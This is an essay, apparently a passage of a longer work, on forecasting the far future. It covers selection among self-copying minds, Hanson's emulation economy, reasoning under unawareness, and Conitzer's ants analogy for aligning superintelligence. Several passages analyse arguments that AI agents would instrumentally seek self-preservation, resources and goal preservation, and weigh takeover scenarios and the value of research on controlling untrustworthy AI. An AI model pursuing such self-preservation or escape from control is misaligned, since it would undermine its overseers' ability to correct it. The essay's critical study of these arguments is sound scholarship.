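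Drexler applies the idea to anything that can get itself copied, including genes, rumours, and machines that a company's rivals take apart and imitate. He concludes that competition, if it continues, "will mold our technological future to the contours of the limits of the possible". Edge's *Drexler's Law* gives a shorter version: physical technology evolves towards limits set by physical law.

Life is a counterexample from Drexler's own book. In billions of years, it has never replaced its protein machinery with anything stronger, because evolution works by small changes and an organism cannot shut down to replace its parts. Competition also favours whatever wins customers or battles, which may not be what engineers find most impressive. Airlines, for example, competed mainly on price, and passengers have had no supersonic airliner since Concorde stopped flying in 2003.

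A single world government could also stop the process. By deciding who could be copied, it might keep a slow-spreading kind in the majority indefinitely. Drexler argues that local bans cannot hold technology back, because people elsewhere will carry on. So selection supports the forecast that if many independent beings can copy themselves and nobody controls them all, the ones that spread will be common.

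Selection can favour one kind of mind over another only if copies resemble the original. If minds merged freely and rewrote themselves every week, like Roden's hyperplastic agents, there might be no lasting kinds to select. Biologists face a mild version of this problem with bacteria, which pass genes to unrelated neighbours, but they can still trace the genes when the family tree is tangled. We might likewise trace some smaller pattern that posthumans copied from one another, but only if the copying was reliable.

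### Goals that serve other goals

*The Basic AI Drives* (2008), by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, and Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) start from what beings want instead of what spreads. An *instrumental* goal is something a being wants because it helps with something else. A being that wants to calculate π and one that wants the world to be gloobish have very different final goals, but both need energy, and neither is likely to succeed if someone destroys it first. Bostrom therefore expects a wide range of intelligent agents to seek resources, protect themselves, improve their own thinking and technology, and keep their present goals.

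We can sometimes predict a choice without knowing the goal. For example, a machine might face two doors. The left door leads to one outcome, and the right door leads to a hall from which the machine can choose any of three others. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the one it wants most, it has a three in four chance of taking the right door. Money and energy are like the hall, because they keep many outcomes within reach.

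In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to investigate what agents with randomly chosen desires would do. He finds that they tend to prefer options that give them more choices later, to preserve their desires, and to leave less to chance. But he finds no similar tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources. He concludes that the argument gives at best weak support to Bostrom's fear that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe.

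A defender can answer that nobody will build a machine with random desires, and that people will give machines large tasks in the physical world, most of which need energy. This reply is plausible, but it makes the argument less general, because the argument then depends on what the builders want and on their getting it.

The example of the doors also depends on how we count outcomes. Suppose the three outcomes beyond the hall look different to us but are equally gloobish, and the machine cares only about gloobishness. Then it has only two outcomes to compare, and the chance that it prefers the right door falls to one in two. The philosopher Christian Tarsney makes a related point in *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025). He thinks there is some truth in the claim that agents will seek power, but that we cannot always tell which of two options gives an agent more power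 without knowing something about its final goals. He finds the claim more useful for predicting the behavior of agents that have a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power.

The concept of a goal might not apply at all. According to *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a cornerstone of Drexler's outlook is his distrust of thinking about AI in human terms. A comment on the essay credits him with the idea of "superintelligent systems without superintelligent agents". Such a system might divide a large problem among many programs, each of which would do its part and stop. If no part of the system had a goal beyond its own small task, survival might serve no purpose.

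In that case, selection could still produce some of the same behaviour. A bacterium has no plans, yet it takes in energy and repairs damage, because bacteria that failed to do so left few descendants. Selection therefore supports the forecast that common beings in the far future will gather energy and resist destruction, separately from the argument that assumes they have goals.

### *The Age of Em*

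None of these methods tells us much about how posthumans would live together. Hanson complains in *My Critique Of Drexler* that Drexler is careful about machines but improvises about society. Drexler expected advanced nanotechnology to make people so rich that they would feel they had enough. Hanson replies that most economists gave up that idea long ago, and that people who were much richer would still work hard to get more.

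Hanson, who had argued against Vinge in 1998 that posthumans need not be unknowable, made his own forecast in *The Age of Em* (2016). An *em*, or emulation, is made by scanning a particular human brain in great detail and running a model of it on a computer. Hanson assumes that ems think and feel much as the scanned people did. He then applies what economists and other social scientists know about humans to a world in which workers are software.

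The most important result is that wages should fall close to the cost of running an em. Suppose it costs £1 an hour to run an em, and employers will pay £5 an hour for her work. Anyone who runs another copy of her can make £4 an hour, so people will keep making copies until the wage is close to £1. Human wages do not usually fall this far, because it takes about twenty years to raise and train a new worker. Hanson expects most ems to work most of the time for little more than it costs to run them, and to descend from fewer than a thousand especially productive people.

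He also forecasts that a typical em will think about a thousand times as fast as a human. She may make a copy of herself to do a few hours' work, after which the copy either ends or retires to a slower speed, which is cheaper to run. The economy would double every month or so, and the whole period might last only a year or two in human time. A period that short is at least consistent with Karnofsky's arithmetic, under which monthly doubling could continue for no more than twenty years.

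The economist Bryan Caplan objected that owners would copy the most docile people they could find, so ems would in effect be slaves. Hanson answered that docility is only one of the qualities that make workers useful, and that the most productive people today are not especially docile. His reply is fair for jobs that call for initiative but less convincing for routine ones.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander's review of the book raised a more serious objection, that ems would not stay human for long. If engineers can edit minds, competition will favour minds edited to want nothing but work. Hanson thinks large improvements would be hard, because a brain is like an old program full of tangled connections, in which most big changes break something. He therefore expects early ems to differ from us only in small ways, and he limits his forecasts to the period before anyone learns to make larger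 changes. If he is right, his evidence about humans still applies, but only because he is describing human minds in very unusual circumstances. The book would then be a poor guide to minds truly unlike ours.

Hanson also assumed that people would learn to emulate brains before they built human-level AI in any other way. He had asked experienced AI researchers how far their own fields had come in twenty years, and they typically said 5 to 10 per cent of the way to human ability. At that rate, reaching human ability would take centuries. His assumption now looks much weaker, because language models already do a great deal of skilled work, while nobody has emulated a human brain.

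The argument about wages applies to any worker that people can copy for less than its work is worth, including ems and AI systems not derived from a human mind. But it requires separate parties who compete and trade. If a thousand copies of one mind regarded themselves as a single person, they might refuse to undercut one another, and wages would fall only if some other mind could do the job. If one mind did all the work and owned everything it produced, nobody would pay it or set a price on its time, so the concept of a wage would not apply.

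## Reasoning and planning for possibilities no one has thought of

Hanson could have given a probability to engineers building human-level AI before anyone emulated a brain, because he had thought of it, but nobody can do this for a possibility that has never occurred to them. Probabilities are shares of a fixed total, and we need a complete list of possibilities before we can divide the total among them. A gambler may have no idea which horse will win, but her race card names every runner. Someone forecasting the distant future has a card with an unknown number of names missing. This condition is called *unawareness*, and it differs from ordinary uncertainty about which of the listed possibilities will come true.

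The philosophers Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, count a person as aware of a possibility only if she could take it into account in the decision she faces without first gathering evidence or thinking further. So she may be unaware of something because she lacks the concept or because it has slipped her mind. When Icelanders built their first hydropower plant in 1904, they could have imported coal instead. Hydropower was a good choice, and one of the best reasons for it was that burning coal could warm the climate. Scientists had already discovered this, but the Icelanders were unaware of it when they made their decision.

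Steele and Stefánsson imagine an Australian conservationist in the 1920s who wants to get rid of the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She asks whether a certain moth would eat it, but never whether the moth might become a pest itself. The real moth controlled the cactus without becoming a pest. But the cane toad, which Australians released in 1935 to eat beetles in the sugar fields, became one of the country's worst pests.

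### The catch-all hypothesis

A forecaster can complete her list of possibilities by adding "something other than everything above", which the physicist and philosopher Abner Shimony called the *catch-all hypothesis*. She can give it a probability, and the scientific theories that nobody had thought of in Newton's or Darwin's day are a good reason not to make it tiny. Weighing evidence is harder, because she must estimate how likely the evidence would be if each hypothesis were true, including the catch-all.

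Suppose a doctor in Naples in 1495 hears that a soldier has sores. He gives leprosy a probability of 0.6, smallpox 0.3 and "something else" 0.1. Then he learns that the sores spread within weeks and have lasted for months. Leprosy usually develops more slowly and smallpox sores heal sooner, so he would expect this in only 4 per cent of leprosy cases and 2 per cent of smallpox cases. If *x* is the chance of seeing it when the disease is something else, then by Bayes's theorem

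probability of leprosy = (0.6 × 0.04)/(0.6 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.1*x*).

The probability of leprosy is 80 per cent if *x* is 0, 40 per cent if *x* is 0.3, and 20 per cent if *x* is 0.9. The doctor has no way to choose between these figures because he doesn't know what the other disease might be or how its sores behave. The numbers are invented, but Naples did have Europe's first recorded outbreak of syphilis that year, and no doctor there had it among the diseases he considered.

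He can still compare the diseases he knows about, since leprosy is four times as likely as smallpox whatever *x* is. Similarly, evidence can show that one scenario for the year 2200 is more probable than another without showing that either is at all probable.

Steele and Stefánsson doubt that the catch-all makes sense in its widest form. They say that to think of "all the other ways the world might be", a person would need some grasp of the complete set of possibilities, including those she cannot describe. This requirement seems too strict. The doctor understands "neither leprosy nor smallpox" as well as he understands the names of the two diseases, and he doesn't need a catalogue of every possible disease to do so. Steele and Stefánsson accept a more modest catch-all for people who expect to learn of new possibilities. It stands for whatever the person thinks she may have left out.

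People usually shrink the catch-all by discovering what is in it, as doctors did with syphilis. Steele and Stefánsson allow that humanity may never fill some of the gaps in its awareness. Any possibilities that humans cannot grasp will stay in the catch-all, however much we discover.

### Counting the kinds seen only once

There is a way to estimate how often something unlisted will turn up. Alan Turing devised it while breaking German naval codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. The *Good–Turing estimate* is

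chance that the next observation is of a new kind = (kinds seen exactly once)/(observations).

Suppose a historian lists 120 past social transformations with the main cause of each, and 18 of the causes appear only once. The estimated chance that the next transformation will have a cause not on the list is 18/120, or 0.15.

To see why this works, she could shuffle the cards and turn them over one at a time. The last card will show a cause she has not yet seen only if it is one of the 18 whose cause appears once, which has a chance of 18 in 120. The next transformation is like a 121st card from the same pack, so its chance of having a new cause should be about the same, and she can calculate that chance without describing the cause.

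But past observations can be used to estimate how often something new will turn up only if future observations come from the same source. Someone who has trapped 120 butterflies in a Kent meadow, including 18 species she has caught only once, can expect about 15 per cent of her next catch there to be new to her. If she moves the trap to Borneo, nearly all of her catch will be new to her. A future in which posthumans cause most of the transformations may differ from our past as much as Borneo differs from Kent. New causes of transformation could also become rarer than in the past, for example under a very stable world government.

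The estimate also depends on how the historian sorts her cards. If she counts printing and the telegraph as separate causes, each may appear only once, but if she files both under "better communication", that cause appears at least twice. A cause that is new to her cards also may not require a new concept. For example, no society has yet been transformed by an asteroid strike, but we already understand what that would mean.

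### Making room for a new possibility

When somebody thinks of a new possibility, the old probabilities have to change to make room for it. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose that they should all shrink by the same proportion. Suppose a forecaster thinks that the world's main source of energy in 2200 will be sunlight, fission or fusion, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A physicist then proposes a fourth source, and the forecaster gives it a probability of 0.2. This leaves 0.8 for the other three, so she multiplies each by 0.8, which gives 0.4, 0.24 and 0.16 and keeps the ratios between them the same.

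The rule reverses what Bayesians do when evidence eliminates a possibility. If experiments later show that the fourth source cannot work, the forecaster redistributes its 0.2 probability among the others in proportion, which returns them to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The rule does not specify how much probability she should initially give the fourth source.

In the working-paper version, Karni and Vierø (2010) apply the idea to several discoveries. They say Columbus could have considered sinking, turning back or reaching India, but not finding a new continent. He had the concepts for it, though, since any sailor could have said "land that nobody at home has heard of". In another example, people were unaware of a link between two familiar things. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. Mosquitoes bred in the bowls and spread yellow fever, the disease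 the doctors were trying to cure.

Steele and Stefánsson object that a discovery can itself be evidence about the old possibilities. In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late. You become convinced that they are having an affair, not just good friends. Then someone suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday.

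Suppose that before that evening you thought friendship 20 times as likely as an affair. You would have put the probability of a secret visit like this at 0.8 if they were having an affair and 0.01 if they were only friends. After you see the visit, the odds are 1 × 0.8 to 20 × 0.01, or 4 to 1 in favour of an affair. Once you think of the party, a secret visit between friends seems less strange, so you raise 0.01 to 0.08. The odds are now 0.8 to 1.6, which makes friendship twice as likely as an affair. Under reverse Bayesianism, the odds would have stayed at 4 to 1 in favour of an affair.

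A defender of the rule could say that "they are only friends" changes meaning once you have thought of the party, so the rule never applied to it. Steele and Stefánsson reasonably call this ad hoc. They allow that the rule may hold in more limited settings, such as when scientists add a new theory to a set of rivals. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extended the approach to discoveries that rule out some of the old possibilities.

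The discoveries that matter most for the distant future will probably be like the surprise party. After learning that minds can be copied and merged, Ines has to rethink what she expected about wages, debts and elections, and she can't do that by multiplying all her old probabilities by the same factor, such as 0.8.

### DiGiovanni's argument

Unawareness is most troubling for people who want to do as much good as possible for everyone, however distant in space or time. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that this aim gives them no reason to prefer any action to any other. In *Cluelessness* (2026), he sets out the argument in three steps:

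1. To prefer one action to another on these grounds, we need some reason to expect that an ideal version of ourselves, who could add up all the consequences, would find it better.
2. If our understanding of the consequences is too coarse, we have no such reason.
3. Our understanding of the consequences for the whole future is too coarse.

For example, "AI with goals we don't share takes over" covers both a future in which machines turn everything they can reach into paperclips and one in which they leave humans 1 per cent of it. We cannot say precisely how likely each is, and we know even less about what the catch-all contains. DiGiovanni therefore considers many reasonable ways of filling in the gaps, and counts one action as better than another only if it does better under all of them.

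DiGiovanni applies this to research on controlling untrustworthy AI systems. Depending on what we assume about the unknowns, the research might lower the chance that such systems take over and spread through space by up to 2 percentage points, or raise it by up to 1, for instance by making companies complacent. He says he made these figures up, since he thinks nobody has grounds for more precise ones. Because the research is good on some assumptions and bad on others, he concludes that we should suspend judgement about whether it does good overall.

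A common reply is that we can ignore the effects nobody has thought of because they are as likely to be good as bad. DiGiovanni answers that discovering one of these effects should change our expectations about the rest, so that good and bad no longer seem equally likely. This answer fails on its own, because someone who knows that a coin is bent, but not which way, can reasonably think heads and tails equally likely before the first toss, even though the result will change her mind.

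His point about how people discover effects is stronger. The many considerations people have already thought of are the "tosses" we have seen, and they are not a fair sample. People who are keen to act may think more readily of reasons for acting, and most of us hear only the ideas that circulate among our friends. So we can't assume that the effects we have missed resemble those we have found, and we don't know in which direction they differ. The Good–Turing estimate has the same weakness when the next observation comes from a different population than the earlier ones.

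If the argument applied to everything, nobody could sensibly choose a birthday present, since presents also have effects nobody has thought of. DiGiovanni exempts such choices because we understand how they work and have often made them successfully. *The Train to Arbitraryland* objects that it is unclear where our understanding becomes too coarse for us to trust a best guess. An unclear boundary can still have clear cases on either side, just as some people are definitely bald and others definitely are not. But many plans fall between choosing a birthday present and shaping the fate of the cosmos, though a vaccination programme meant to save lives over the next thirty years is much closer to choosing a present.

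*Unawareness as a computational constraint* suggests that a person who overlooks a consideration often has all the relevant facts but has not put them together. On this view, her estimate is like a chess program's evaluation of a position after one second. More time might reverse it, but it is still worth using. The comparison fits considerations that we could work out from what we know, but not those that depend on concepts nobody has yet. We also trust the program's quick evaluations because we have checked thousands of them against longer analyses and game results, which nobody has done for judgements about the next million years.

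A further reply accepts DiGiovanni's way of comparing actions and argues that his conclusion still does not follow. According to Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, it won first place among 76 essays in a competition for critiques of the argument, which DiGiovanni helped to judge. Its author is the philosopher Elliott Thornley. A simplified case shows the idea. Suppose there are only two reasonable ways of filling in the gaps, and three options have these values:

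| Option | First way | Second way |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −10 |
| B | −10 | 10 |
| C | −2 | −2 |

By DiGiovanni's standard, neither A nor B is better than C, because each does worse than C in one column. But we could toss a coin and do A if it lands heads and B if it lands tails. This has an expected value of 0 in both columns, which is better than C's value in either. So we have a reason to prefer the coin toss to C, even though we know nothing about which column is right.

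This refutes the claim that no action is ever preferable to any other, but it gives little practical help, because it rules out C without helping us choose between A and B. The judges did not change their minds, and one pointed out that the best option in one column may be terrible in another. To use the method on a real decision, we would also have to recognise an option that is best in none of the columns, even though we could not list every column.

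Even if DiGiovanni is right, he has undermined only reasons that depend on the total consequences for everyone. He says that honesty and compassion could still guide us. He also says that people who think it is permissible to set aside effects they are clueless about should arguably focus on nearer problems.

### Keeping options open

We can sometimes plan for a surprise without describing it. Suppose a town can flood a valley for a reservoir now, which seems to be worth 10, or wait twenty years to decide, which would lose 1. There is a 15 per cent chance that during those years people will discover a reason nobody has yet thought of that makes flooding worth −100. Flooding now has an expected value of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. If the town waits, it can leave the valley alone if such a reason turns up, so the expected value is 0.85 × 10 − 1 = 7.5.

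The example assumes that the unknown reason counts against flooding the valley, but it could instead favor flooding it at once. The town still has a reason to wait, whatever people discover, because it can flood the valley later but can't easily restore farms and woods that are under a reservoir.

Keeping options open is harder when waiting also closes some of them. If the town has no other water, most of its people may leave within twenty years. Keeping an option open also leaves it available to people who would misuse it. The calculation also needed an estimate of how bad the surprise might be, which nobody can derive from the catch-all. Steele and Stefánsson argue that people can still learn to recognise situations in which they are likely to have missed something. Their example is cooling the climate by reflecting sunlight away from the Earth, where even supporters admit that scientists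 cannot yet predict the consequences of doing it worldwide.

People also close off options without noticing when they plan for a future too much like the present. In 2026 a critic of animal-welfare groups argued that many of their plans have this flaw. The groups expect AI to solve the technical problems of cultivated meat, which is grown from cells without killing animals. They also expect farm lobbies to keep trying to ban it, so the movement will still need campaigners and policy experts. The critic said that an AI able to do scientists' work could also do the campaigners', and that nobody has shown that present laws and lobbies would still matter in such a world. In the critic's view, the only plausible futures are ones in which AI progress slows down or the world becomes radically strange.

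That last claim is too strong. Laws and habits can outlast the conditions that produced them, and machines may do most research for several years while parliaments still decide what people may eat. The critic also accepts that ordinary campaigning may make sense for anyone who expects AI to develop slowly or thinks its effects are too hard to predict. But the objection does expose an inconsistency in plans that assume one enormous change and no change in anything connected with it. An organisation can check for this by listing what it takes for granted, such as voters, shops and farmers who need an income, and asking which would survive the change it expects.

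### Leaving the description to later judges

We could also try to avoid the problem by aiming for whatever later and wiser judges would endorse on reflection, rather than for something we describe ourselves, such as prosperity or freedom. The catch-all would then cause less trouble, because the judges could specify what it contains.

When Benjamin Franklin died in 1790, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, which were to lend the money to young married craftsmen who had served an apprenticeship. Fewer people qualified as apprenticeship declined. But Franklin also directed that after two hundred years the cities and their states should spend what remained as they thought best, "not presuming to carry my views farther". By then the Boston fund held almost $5 million. People in both cities argued over who should receive the money, and the Boston dispute went to court. But the instruction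 to spend it as they thought best still applied, because it did not depend on there being any apprentices.

When we defer to later judges, we can expect them to have better answers to our questions or to have replaced some of the questions. A scholar in 1500 might have asked later astronomers to work out which planets would favour an emperor's marriage. Astronomers now know far more about planets, but they no longer ask that question. If he had told his heirs to arrange marriages by whatever the best astronomers recommended, they would now have no instructions. He would have done better to tell them to arrange marriages however well-informed people thought best.

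Even the more open instruction relies on some of his concepts. It works only if there are still marriages and we can tell who is well informed. "Whatever they would endorse on reflection" also requires judges, endorsement and some difference between reflecting and merely changing one's mind. If a thousand copies of Ines reflect separately and reach three different conclusions, the instruction gives us no way to choose among them. And as with Paul's vampires, the judges may approve of what they have become only because they have become it.

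The scholar could also reasonably object to the results. Judges in Leuven today would tell him to tolerate heretics, which he might consider a disaster for the heretics' souls. If he left every decision to these judges, he would get protection against smallpox, which he would have welcomed, but also many things he would have wanted to prevent. He might come to agree with the judges if he learned what they know, or he might have to become a different person first.

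### What ants could ask of humans

The computer scientist Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, tests requests of this kind by supposing that humans had to do what ants want, as we hope a superintelligence would do what we want. He assumes that the humans obey and asks what the ants should request. Most of his scenarios appear here in simplified form:

| What the ants request | What the humans do |
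|---|---|
| Help with familiar tasks | Build bridges and kill anteaters, but never study disease, which destroys many colonies |
| A reward for killing anteaters | Farm anteaters and release them beside the nests in order to kill them |
| Information only | Report where food is, but fail to explain a fungus |
| Only actions that ants can recognise | Lead infected ants away, but use no fungicide |
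| Protection for the ant hill as it is | Fill other planets with laboratories devoted to the ants' safety, while the ants stay on Earth |
| Whatever ants would want if they understood | Set up a council to work it out, which has some ants sent off at close to the speed of light |

Conitzer finds none of these completely satisfactory. In the last, which is like leaving the description to later judges, the council has given up asking the ants and relies on theories about what they would want. Conitzer doubts that there is always an answer to what they would want, because an ant that could understand spaceflight would be a very different creature. If the council just maximised the ants' pleasure, it would be following its own ideas about what is good for them. He thinks we could more comfortably leave such decisions to a superintelligence if there are facts about right and wrong for it to discover,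 though even then we might not like what it found.

The ants do best when they ask for a result in their own terms and let the humans choose the means. An ant with no concept of a fungus can still benefit from a request that amounts to "keep the colonies alive". In the scenario where humans protect the ant hill, they guard the ants against diseases, meteorites and volcanoes that no ant could have mentioned. But the ants miss whatever they might have gained from changing how they live. The request may also place a heavy burden on other beings, because whole planets full of humans work for a single species.

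Ants are a poor guide to our own position if humans can learn new concepts from a patient teacher. Conitzer considers this possibility but doubts it, partly because physicists have made little progress towards an intuitive understanding of quantum mechanics. That is weak evidence, since physicists can reason with amplitudes they cannot picture. If the judges could explain even part of their plans, people, unlike ants, could ask them to keep alive everyone who wants to live, to explain any other large change before making it, and to wait for an answer. The word "alive" might become hard to apply, as it did when 900 versions of Ines merged. But the judges could describe the merger to each version beforehand and ask whether she would count it as dying.
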